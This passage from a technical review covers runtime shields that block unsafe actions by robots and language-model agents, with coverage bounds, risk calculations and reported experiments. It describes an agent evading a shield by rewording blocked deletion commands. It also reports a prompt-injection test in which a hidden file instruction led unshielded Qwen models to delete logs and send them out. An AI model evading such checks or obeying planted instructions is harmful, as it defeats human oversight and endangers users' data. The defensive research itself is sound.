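The file agent's automaton is a small program that takes labels as input, and the update rule runs this program on sets of labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) does this for a much wider class of programs, in which neural networks supply some values and ordinary code processes them. It uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets, such as "an integer from 1 to 3", instead of on single values. Each operation must return a description that covers every result it could produce from any values in the sets it was given. If the network's prediction set contains the true value with probability 1 − ε, the program's final set contains the true answer with at least that probability.

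In one of their examples, a program counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of a photograph. The correct answer is 2, but the object detector misses someone, so without prediction sets the program returns 1. With prediction sets, the detector reports one person who is definitely in that area and two who may be, so the program returns the range 1 to 3. The program can also calibrate its final answer directly, by measuring how far its counts usually are from the truth, which here gives 1 plus or minus 1, or 0 to 2. Both ranges contain the truth with high probability, so the program takes their overlap, 1 to 2.

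The overlap is right only if both ranges are, so they must share the permitted error. For 95% coverage overall, one range could have a 2% chance of error and the other 3%. The extra calibration is most useful in long programs, where each operation can enlarge the sets until they contain almost anything. Ramalingam and colleagues apply it at every intermediate point where they can.

A shield could borrow this idea by training a network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history, as Li and colleagues did, and calibrating a prediction set for that state. Checking actions only against the states in both this set and *Q* would block fewer steps. Requiring an action to be safe in every state in either set would block more, but it could protect the user after a bad label set had removed the true state from *Q*. Either version would need a calibration set of whole runs with known states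 for each policy.

Many policies depend on several facts, such as whether the agent can write to a directory and whether the directory is protected. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that predict several facts and then use logic to derive an answer. If each fact has its own prediction set, the probability that at least one set omits the true value can be as high as the sum of the individual error rates. Splitting a total limit of 5% equally among ten facts leaves 0.5% for each, which raises the minimum number of calibration examples for each value of a fact from 19 to 199. The sets also get larger, and the shield has to consider every combination of their values.

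Bortolotti and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by also calibrating a set of possible final answers, then removing facts and answers that are logically inconsistent with each other. For instance, if the task is to add two handwritten digits, they drop the pair (4, 6) when 10 is not among the possible sums. They prove that one round of removal eliminates every inconsistency. This method helps a shield only if the rules are correct, since a wrong rule could remove the true facts or answer.

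### What to do when the shield permits nothing

A classical shield always has at least one permitted action, but a shield that acts on sets may have none. The intersection rule considers only the current set, so it may permit a move after which the robot cannot tell apart two states that require opposite actions. Carr and colleagues avoid this by planning over sets of states. Their shield permits an action only if, from every set that could result, the robot can still avoid the bad states and reach the goal.

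This kind of planning works only if there is a way to guarantee safety. Scarbro and Mangal ran a version of this shield on their own benchmarks. In a task where the observations nearly identified the state, it failed in 1.5% of runs and never got stuck. On a taxiing task with real perception data, it found no set of states from which it could guarantee safety, and it got stuck in 91% of runs. In a task with 50 states and only three possible observations, it got stuck in 99% of runs.

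A designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens in a stuck state. Scarbro and colleagues mention options such as halting, taking another reading and alerting a human operator, but do not test them.

Halting is safe for the file agent because it can't delete anything while halted, but halting is not always safe for a vehicle. The robot in the taxiing model moves forward at every step whichever action it chooses, so it cannot stop. The results include stuck runs as finished and don't show what would happen next. For a real aircraft, the model would need a "stop" action with its own risk.

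Another reading can help if it adds information. A camera image from a slightly different angle may rule out some of the possible states, but running the same classifier again on the same shell command will usually return the same set. It is dangerous to let the agent rewrite a blocked command until the shield permits it. If the label set for each version of a deletion command had an independent 5% chance of omitting "delete", the agent would have a 64% chance of getting at least one version past the shield in 20 attempts. A shield that allows retries needs to limit their number and divide the permitted error probability among them.

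Referring the step to a person, as the dialog box did at step 4, can settle the question only if the person pays attention. People missed most of the dangerous commands in the test that Hyrax reported, and a shield with large prediction sets could make this worse by asking often. The proof does not cover such mistakes. Under the file agent's policy, a click on "approve" counts as a correct "confirm" even if the user never read the question, so the guarantee can hold even if the user loses the files.

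## From an error rate per step to a guarantee for a whole task

A miss rate or a coverage level describes a single label, but the file agent's user cares about the chance of losing files over the whole task. The classifier has 50 chances to be wrong in a 50-step task.

### Adding up the steps

With correct labels, the shield never permits a violation. A run can therefore become unsafe only if the classifier makes at least one harmful error along the way. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Over a horizon of H steps,

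P(unsafe run) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H

where e_t is the probability of a harmful labelling error at step *t*. If no step has an error probability above *e*, the risk for the task is at most H · *e*.

For the file agent, harmful errors include false approvals as well as missed deletions. Suppose that 0.5% of its steps are unapproved deletions, that the classifier misses 5% of these, and that it labels 0.1% of all other steps "confirm". Missed deletions add 0.025% to the risk at each step, and false approvals add about 0.1%. Over 50 steps, the bound is 6.2%. False approvals account for four-fifths of it, although their rate is a fiftieth of the miss rate, because they can occur at nearly every step.

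The union bound makes no assumption about how errors at different steps are related, but its error rates must hold in the runs the shielded agent produces. The bound can be loose, since a false approval does no harm unless the agent later deletes something without permission.

### The product formula

If errors are independent and occur with probability *e* at each of H steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^H. When the target error rate for the whole task is low, this is only slightly smaller than the union bound, H*e*. With an error rate of 0.02% per step and 50 steps, the union bound gives 1% and the product formula gives 0.995%.

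Ray derives two versions of the formula for the risk that the shield misses at least one violation in a task of *H* steps. If the agent proposes a violation at every step, the risk is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*, where *β* is the miss rate. If each step is a violation with probability *q*, independently of the others, the risk is 1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*. With 50 steps and a miss rate of 5%, the risk is 92% if the agent attempts a violation at every step and 1.2% if *q* is 0.5%.

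The choice between these versions greatly affects how much the shield must block. To keep the risk of a 50-step task at 1%, the miss rate must be 0.02% in the all-violation case but can be 4% when *q* is 0.5%. The artificial judge that Ray used to check the theory would block 85% of harmless actions at the lower miss rate and 23% at the higher one.

However, *q* describes the agent, not the classifier. Classical soundness holds for every agent, and an operator who relies on the weighted formula loses that generality. A new model, or a web page with hidden instructions, could suddenly raise *q*. Ray's derivation also assumes that the shield's decisions do not affect later proposals. That assumption fails if the agent tries another command after the shield blocks a deletion.

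### How dependence changes the risk

The average error rate does not determine the risk for a task. In the table below, the classifier is wrong about 1% of labels in every row:

| How the errors are related | At least one error in 50 steps | Two particular labels both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No two occur in the same task | 50% | 0% |
| They are independent | 39.5% | 0.01% |
| They all fall in 2% of tasks, where half of the labels are wrong | 2% | 0.5% |
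| They always occur together | 1% | 1% |

With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, the average task contains half an error in each case. If errors always occur together, 1% of tasks contain 50 errors each and the rest contain none. If no two errors occur in the same task, half of all tasks contain exactly one. By the union bound, at most 50% of tasks contain an error, however the errors are distributed. The first row shows that this limit can't be lowered without further assumptions.

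The third row is probably closest to practice. The 2% could be users who write in a language on which the classifier performs badly. When one error is enough to cause harm, this clustering makes a task safer than it would be if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks that would have failed anyway.

When a violation requires two errors, clustering makes it more likely. Suppose the policy requires the user to approve a deletion twice, in answer to two separate questions. The shield then wrongly unlocks deletion only if the classifier misreads both answers. If the errors were independent, this would happen in 0.01% of cases. But the classifier tends to misread both answers from the users in the third row's example, which makes the overall rate 50 times higher.

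The same problem arises when an engineer adds a second classifier and blocks an action if either one flags it. If each misses 1% of violations, the joint miss rate is 0.01% only if their misses are independent. Ray gives limits that hold however the errors are related. The probability that both miss a violation is between max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) and the smaller of their individual miss rates, β₁ and β₂, which here means between 0% and 1%. The combined false-alarm rate is between the larger of the two individual rates and their sum. The second classifier might therefore catch no additional violations while doubling the number of harmless actions blocked.

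An engineer can avoid this guesswork by treating the pair as one classifier and counting the violations that both miss. But showing that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 violations with no joint misses, so the evidence may support only a much weaker claim.

### Calibrating each step or the whole task

Ray proves two guarantees for a task with a permitted risk of δ. One applies when the shield's threshold is set so that the expected miss rate is at most δ/H. By the union bound, the expected risk for the task is then at most δ, even if every step is a violation. The proof requires that the violations in the calibration set be exchangeable with those the agent proposes in use, but it allows errors within a task to depend on each other in any way.

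The other guarantee comes from counting each whole task as one calibration example. The loss is 1 if any violation in the task scores below the threshold and 0 otherwise. This loss never increases as the shield becomes more cautious, so conformal risk control applies to it directly, at level δ instead of δ/H.

Here are the minimum amounts of data for a 50-step task with a permitted risk of 1%, assuming that 0.5% of actions are violations:

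| What the engineer calibrates | Examples, marginal guarantee | Examples, 95% confidence | Actions to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step, at 0.02% | 4,999 violations | 14,978 violations | 1 million or 3 million |
| Whole tasks, at 1% | 99 tasks | 299 tasks | 4,950 or 14,950 |

Calibrating on whole tasks takes about 200 times less reviewing. Dependence between steps does not add to the reviewing, because each recorded task already includes any clustering. Park and colleagues' braking shield avoided the factor H similarly, because the classifier only had to recognise the first unsafe state in each run.

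Much of the saving in data comes from relying on how rarely this agent misbehaves. With 1,000 calibration tasks and a 1% target, the rule tolerates nine tasks in which a violation gets through. If only nine tasks contain a violation, the shield can permit everything and still meet the target. The guarantee is then correct for the recorded agent, but the same shield would not restrain a worse one. The per-step guarantee needs more data, but it still holds if violations become more frequent, as long as the kinds of violation stay the same.

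Ray's whole-task loss counts only missed violations. For the file agent, the engineer could instead count a task as lost if the shield would have let through any deletion before a genuine approval, including deletions that follow a false "confirm". The caution setting would again have to move the "delete" and "confirm" thresholds in opposite directions.

An engineer who wants the stronger per-step guarantee can reduce the number of steps that depend on the classifier. If code labels 45 of the 50 steps exactly, only five can contain a labelling error. Each of the five can then have a risk of 0.2%, and the marginal rule needs 499 violations instead of 4,999.

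### Putting the confusion matrix into the model

Adding up error rates leaves out what happens after an error. A robot that misreads its position once may recover at the next step, so a bound that counts the first misreading as a failure can be much too pessimistic. Probabilistic model checking can account for recovery. A probabilistic model checker is a program that exhaustively analyses a finite model of a random process, and it can compute the chance that the process reaches a bad state within a given number of steps.

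In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied this to the aircraft taxiing system that Scarbro and colleagues later used in their shielding experiment. The classifier, a network that Boeing developed, labels states by estimating the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. A fixed controller then turns each label into a steering action, without a shield.

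Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera, the weather and the network with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each label for each true state. This is the matrix for the aircraft's heading, from 11,108 images:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
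| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become the probabilities of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the chain draws a position reading and a heading reading from the rows for the true state, looks up the controller's action for those readings, and moves the aircraft.

The published numbers are enough to calculate the probability of one route to failure. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 27%, the controller needlessly turns right, mostly because the network misclassifies the heading as left. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right, and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle. The controller makes that turn with probability 3.7%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1.0% chance of failing this way within two steps.

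The multiplication assumes that the second reading is independent of the first once the true state is known. That assumption can be too optimistic here because this route needs two misreadings. If the second misreading occurred only in the lighting conditions that cause the first, the chance would be 3.7% instead of 1.0%, with the same confusion matrix. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume that images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They also draw the position and heading errors separately, and note that a joint matrix would be more precise.

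Their safety check on the network relies even more heavily on independence. The check rejects 17.9% of images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts, which is consistent with their finding that the system almost never aborts. But if fog caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures would probably be rejected too.

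The matrix also contains zeros. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, so the chain gives that error a probability of zero, but the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried computing confidence intervals for the final risk, but they left out the transitions they had never observed. Computing the plain probabilities for 30 steps took under a tenth of a second, while the interval calculation could not handle more than four steps in two hours.

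*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024) uses Markov models with a neural classifier to construct a controller instead of checking an existing one. An engineer could build a similar model for the file agent, with a confusion matrix over "confirm", "delete" and "other". The model could leave the agent's choice of proposals unspecified and have the checker find the worst sequence. The result would then hold for every agent to which the matrix applies. An agent that phrases its commands differently changes the error rates, so the matrix may not apply to it.

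### Conservative models of perception

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each estimated probability with an interval. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when a detector reports an obstacle.

They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. Each interval covers only the average rate in its bin, and detection may be worse at the far end than at the near end. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it varies within each bin, and widen the bin's interval by that amount on both sides. The model checker then finds the lowest probability of avoiding a collision that the intervals allow.

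With 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75% for the final figure to have 95% confidence, by the union bound again, this time summed over bins instead of steps. This bound covers the chance that the data are misleading, while the model checker accounts for the risk that accumulates during the drive. Intervals are wide for narrow bins because these contain few examples, but wide bins need their intervals widened more to cover the variation within each bin.

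Cleaveland and colleagues ran a test with an artificial detector whose true behaviour they knew. The computed range always contained the actual safety probability, but without the extra widening it did so only for very narrow bins. The proof assumes that the fitted curve does not understate the variation within a bin, which they say was largely true in their case studies.

The model also makes detection depend only on the car's current state. At 35 metres, the artificial detector recognises the obstacle half of the time. If attempts are independent, ten in a row all fail about 0.1% of the time. A real detector might always recognise half of all obstacles and never the other half. It would have the same detection rate at that distance, but ten attempts in a row would all fail 50% of the time. Wider intervals do not help, because both detectors have a true rate of 50%.

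Modeling the classifier's errors separately for each environment condition, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does, can capture some of this dependence. This works for causes that the engineer has thought of and can label, such as darkness or rain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) starts from recorded runs, each with its true and estimated trajectory, and adds an offline check of whether the guarantee holds in the deployment setting.

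### Shields that permit some risk

So far, all the risk has come from wrong labels. But a robot on a slippery floor may have no completely safe action, so even a shield with perfect information has to permit some risk. The difficulty is turning a limit on the risk of each action into a limit on the risk of the whole run.

A common rule compares each action with the safest one available. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, tested such a rule on a two-player version of Snake. While a snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk that each choice at the next junction will soon lead to a collision. It then blocks the choices whose risk is too far above the lowest.

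Heck, Macák and colleagues show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that limiting the risk of each action to a multiple of the minimum does not limit the risk of a whole run. In their example, an agent makes two choices, each between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of disaster, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one risky action raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, so a rule that permits up to twice the minimum risk allows the risky action both times. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 27.1%. With 30 such choices, the same rule would permit a total risk of 96%.

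Scarbro and colleagues use an absolute limit λ instead, and prove that it does give a guarantee for the whole run. If the agent always perceives its state correctly, starts in a state with a permitted action and never gets stuck, then

P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n

With a limit of 10% per step, the bound on the chance of a crash over 30 steps is 96%. The bound is this weak because the shield evaluates each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a robot can either wait safely or take an action with a 10% chance of a crash. The action is within the limit every time, because the robot could wait forever afterwards, so the shield permits it 30 times in a row. Looking further ahead would not help. Scarbro and colleagues use an example like this to show that the bound cannot be improved in general.

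To limit the risk over 30 steps to 1%, λ would have to be about 0.03%. A stricter limit makes the agent more likely to get stuck, and Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck has no useful general bound either. If λ is 10%, for example, an action might lead to safety 1% of the time and otherwise to a state where every action has a risk of 10.1%. The shield permits this action because its total risk is just under 10%, but 99% of the time the agent then gets stuck because every next action exceeds the limit.

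### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield interferes only when necessary. Heck and colleagues prove that when the permitted risk is above zero, no shield can in general keep every agent within that limit and also never interfere with a safe agent.

The proof uses an example with two branches and a permitted risk of 50%. The agent enters the left or right branch with equal probability. In each branch, it can choose a safe action or a fatal one that certainly leads to disaster. An agent that takes the fatal action only in the left branch, or only in the right, has a total risk of 50%, which is just permitted. An agent that takes it in both branches always ends in disaster.

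Suppose the agent is on the left and proposes the fatal action. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield will never observe in this run. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that takes risks only on the left. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action on the right, and so it interferes with an agent that takes risks only on the right.

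A classical shield avoids this problem because it permits no risk, so an action that might lead to disaster is unacceptable regardless of what the agent would do elsewhere.

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one guarantee or the other. Most use the history of the run, because the risk still allowed depends on the risks the agent has already taken. In the earlier example with two risky choices and a limit of 20%, the second risky action is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first.

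An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the branches it did not visit. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighted by the probability of reaching each point, and permits only the safest actions once any more would push the total over the limit. It never interferes with a safe agent. In the two-branch example, however, it allows the fatal action in both branches. Each uses exactly the permitted 50%, so the total risk is 100%.

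A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It permits a risk only after the agent has acted cautiously enough to offset that assumed danger. The shield is safe for every agent, but it permits only the safe actions in the two-branch example, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

A saturated shield divides the permitted risk in advance, for instance by allowing the fatal action on the left but never on the right. It is safe, and making it any more permissive would make it unsafe. There are usually many ways to divide the risk, and the designer has to decide which ones are useful.

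Heck and colleagues make that decision from the agent's behaviour. They start with a classical shield and go through a log of the agent's choices, adding each one to the permitted set if the worst possible agent would still stay within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one needs later.

The shield can also learn while in use, but only between runs. Suppose chance sends the agent left or right, and each side has a fatal action. A shield that updated during a run could allow the fatal action on whichever side the agent went. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, yet the agent would always end in disaster.

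### How the new shields performed

The experiments covered two sizes of a drone delivery task, a power-management problem and a small corridor with slippery cells. These are some of the results for agents trained to pursue reward without regard for safety. Each cell gives the risk of disaster and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted:

| Task | Risk limit | No shield | Classical | Local threshold | Learned between runs | Built from a log |
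|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, all | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Small drone task | 20% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, all | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 5% | 91.2%, all | 0%, 16% | 0%, 16% | 5.0%, 25% | 5.0%, 26% |

The local threshold often either permitted everything or behaved like the classical shield. The shields that learned between runs or used a log stayed within the limit and permitted more than the classical shield, although they still blocked about three-quarters of the agent's choices in the large drone task. But when the agent acted at random in the small drone task, they permitted about 72% of its choices, the same as the classical shield. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so most of what the shield has learned never applies again.

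Shields that ignored the history were usually more restrictive. In the small drone task with a 20% limit, one such shield permitted only 24% of the agent's choices. But in the power-management task, ignoring the history did little harm and sometimes helped, because permissions learned in one run carried over to others. The shields that used the history needed up to a few hundred megabytes of memory and answered at least 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for an agent that calls a language model at every step.

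All of these shields know the true state and the exact probabilities in the model. With a classifier, the labelling risk comes on top of the risk that the shield permits. A run with a learned labeller is identical to one with perfect labels until the first labelling error, so

P(unsafe run) ≤ permitted risk + P(at least one labelling error)

The same reasoning gives the conformal shield a crude guarantee for the whole run. If the coverage level holds at every step of the shielded run, the total risk is at most the bound for perfect perception plus the probability that any prediction set omits the true state. To keep the total risk of a 30-step taxiing run within 2%, divided equally between these two sources and across the steps, each action's risk must be at most about 0.03% and coverage must be about 99.97%. That coverage requires at least 2,999 calibration images, and Scarbro and colleagues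 had 825. The robot got stuck in 85.5% of runs at 99.5% coverage, so with these settings it would probably almost never finish.

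## Adding uncertainty about how the environment responds

Even with perfect labels, a shield that permits some risk needs the probability that each action will lead to each outcome. An engineer can calculate these probabilities for a taxiing robot from the way it moves. Nobody has a model that provides them for an agent that sends emails and runs shell commands. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an objection to shields for language-model agents.

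The alternative is to estimate the probabilities from logs of past runs, but this adds a second source of error besides the wrong labels. Logs are finite, so the estimates are uncertain. The abstract states may also leave out something in the agent's history that affects what happens next.

### From transcripts to transition probabilities

Baheri and Wei build such a model for tool-using agents. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no questions about the transcript, called predicates, and each combination of answers is one abstract state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the run. For each pair of state and action, the model needs the probability of every possible next state, and these probabilities form one row of a table.

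The method relies on four assumptions about the environment. The current state and action must determine the probabilities of the next state, so the rest of the transcript adds no information (the Markov assumption). These probabilities must be the same whichever agent is acting. Harm must be permanent, and halting must always be possible and safe. The engineer also has to list every next state that each row could produce, but not their probabilities.

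Two of the assumptions are easy to accept, because a deleted file stays deleted and the file agent can always halt. It is less clear that the environment responds to all agents in the same way. A file system carries out a deletion the same way whichever agent orders it, but the user is also part of the environment, and may approve more requests from an agent that words them reassuringly than from one that words them alarmingly. The engineer would have to record such differences in the state or the action.

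Estimating a row takes more than counting outcomes, because the agent chooses its actions based on earlier outcomes. If an agent retries a command until it works, for example, the number of observations depends on the outcomes, but standard confidence bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number *n₀* for each row before they look at the logs, and use only the first *n₀* observations. If a row has fewer than *n₀*, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown.

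*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows with a small example that the abstraction can also make observations depend on each other. An abstract state A hides two real states. The first leads to B with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%; otherwise, both lead to C. From B the system always returns to the first real state, and from C to the second. If the system starts in the first real state, its first two exits from A both lead to B with probability 36%. The first exit leads to B with probability 60% and the second with probability 52%, so if they were independent, the probability that both lead to B would be only 31.2%.

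Starre and colleagues solve this with an inequality for martingales, which are sequences whose next change is zero on average given everything so far. The inequality compares each outcome with its probability given the past, so the observations do not have to be independent. Baheri and Wei's proof uses the same kind of inequality.

### Planning for the worst environment the logs allow

Baheri and Wei put a confidence set around each estimated row. The set contains every distribution over the listed next states whose distance from the observed frequencies is at most

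β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here *k* ≥ 2 is the number of possible next states and *R* is the number of rows. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, every set contains its true row. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states, so moving probability *x* from one outcome to another changes the distance by 2*x*. A distribution in the set can therefore shift at most β/2 of probability towards harm.

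Suppose a model has 20 rows, and one row has 4,000 observations and two possible outcomes, one of them harmful. For 95% confidence, β is 0.058. Even if none of the 4,000 observations was harmful, the calculation has to allow for a 2.9% chance of harm each time the agent takes that row's action.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition, which would reduce the 2.9% to about 0.2%. But those intervals require independent observations with a constant probability. Baheri and Wei's sets remain valid for the average probability when the abstraction is not exactly Markov.

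The next step is to compute the highest possible risk of harm within *k* steps, written V_k(s). It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after halting. In any other state it starts at V₀ = 0, and for longer horizons

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over distributions q in the set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

The first maximum covers the worst agent, and the second covers the worst environment consistent with the logs. If V_T at the starting state is at most the permitted risk, the shield meets the template for probabilistic soundness for every agent, with confidence 1 − δ.

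To find a useful shield, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every action, then remove them one at a time. They prefer removals that lower the risk a lot with little loss to the agent, and stop when the bound is low enough. Because the confidence sets cover all shields at once, they can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it.

The operator can also change the language model without recomputing anything. In the architecture that Bensalem and colleagues propose, by contrast, the probabilities describe how often the agent itself meets its requirements, so they must be estimated again from new runs whenever the model changes.

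It is a strong assumption that every possible next state is known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that data alone cannot rule out an outcome that nobody has observed. They assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has some minimum probability. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%, for example, 299 observations without a particular outcome are enough to exclude it with 95% confidence. Assuming a minimum probability helps little with rare disasters, which may be far less likely than any minimum the engineer could justify.

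Their shield also avoids the conflict that Heck and colleagues proved between limiting risk and not interfering with safe agents. Before each action, the agent must divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible outcomes. In the two-branch example, it would announce in advance that the whole allowance goes to the left branch. The shield would then permit the fatal action on the left and block it on the right. Under the worst probabilities consistent with the data, this shield permits exactly the safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it with reinforcement learning. A language-model agent would need some way to announce how it divides its allowance.

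### How the certificates performed

Baheri and Wei first used a seven-by-seven grid whose true probabilities they knew, with an unsafe block in the middle. Moves went wrong 16% of the time, and a run lasted up to 16 steps. They used 12,000 logged runs to build a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true risk with the worst permitted agent was 0.9%.

The bound for this shield tightened from 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3% with 120,000. But discarding surplus observations made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

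When the whole procedure was repeated on 100 independent datasets of 2,500 runs and 100 of 12,000, the true risk was below both the certificate and the 10% limit every time. For each size, 100 successes in 100 trials imply, with 95% confidence, that the certificate fails for at most 3% of datasets.

The second environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It could cause harm by writing or deleting there without confirmation, or by deleting a file elsewhere and then sending data out. The 4,000 logged runs came from a scripted agent that never did either.

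A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact assigned unseen events zero probability, so it forbade nothing. It certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment. Baheri and Wei's shield treated the unseen actions as completely uncertain and blocked those that might lead to harm. It forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs, and the adversary never succeeded. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten observations was just as safe but forbade 80.2% of all pairs.

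In tests, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that shields built from exact estimates often missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples, while shields that used confidence intervals met it. With very small samples, however, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet that level.

Baheri and Wei also ran the file-system shield with seven agents: the scripted one and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, each at two randomness settings. Each agent ran 150 times. In 39 of those runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The language models chose their actions from the full transcript, and the shield still came from the scripted agent's logs. These are the results for the scripted agent and for the models at the lower randomness setting:

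| Agent | Unsafe runs, no shield | Unsafe runs, shield | Successful runs, no shield | Successful runs, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded runs was unsafe, so the average rate of unsafe runs is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model also succeeded more often with the shield. It tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, the model got the confirmation.

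These results support the claim that one certificate can serve several agents, but they do not test labelling. Each model answered by naming one of six tools, and the engineered predicates described the simulated system exactly. The certificate relies on those predicates being correct.

### When history still matters

Baheri and Wei relax the Markov assumption with a number η. Take any two histories that end in the same abstract state, followed by the same action. If the distance between their next-state distributions never exceeds η, the engineer can enlarge every confidence set by η and recompute the bound. This raises the certified risk by at most

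T · η / 2

because each of the T steps can shift at most η/2 of the probability towards harm.

The term that η adds grows quickly on long tasks. To keep it within one percentage point over 50 steps, η must be at most 0.0004. Estimating a single row with two outcomes that precisely would take about 46 million observations, by the formula for β. In practice, the engineer states η as an assumption.

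One can still detect a bad abstraction from logs. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state, given the current state and action, depends on the previous state. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 testable rows on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, four of seven rows showed significant dependence.

Passing the test is weak evidence of independence. In the intact file system, the largest measured distance was 0.084, well within the range expected by chance. But if η were 0.084, it would add 42 percentage points to the certificate's bound for a ten-step task, so the test cannot rule out a dependence large enough to make the certificate useless.

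The test also looks back only one state. A user who has refused three requests may be less likely to approve a fourth, even after several unrelated steps. Looking further back splits the data into smaller groups. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, no row on the grid had enough data left to test. They also warn that an engineer who changes the predicates after a failed test should use separate logs for the final certificate.

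### ProbGuard's model of the agent and environment together

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also uses expert-chosen predicates and estimates transitions from logs. Of the studies included in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it is the only one that addresses probabilistic safety. Its model is a Markov chain without separate actions. Each transition therefore combines what the agent tends to do with how the environment responds, so a new agent needs a new model.

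ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. One of its rules forbids a household robot from staying out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. When the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.8%. To avoid treating unseen transitions as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of each transition that an expert considers possible.

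Wang and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee that, with enough runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. Keeping the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 530 and 100,000 runs for their household tasks. The driving tasks would need far more, because the car stays in the same abstract state over 99.9% of the time and tiny errors in the rare transitions can greatly change the result.

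The driving experiments therefore use a weaker guarantee, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs but assumes that unseen transitions are impossible. That assumption may be reasonable while the same agent keeps behaving as it did in the logs, but it can fail when another agent takes over, as the file-system adversary shows.

The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee did not apply to any of the monitors they tested. Wang and colleagues state this openly and present the results as evidence of practical usefulness. In the household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt:

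| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

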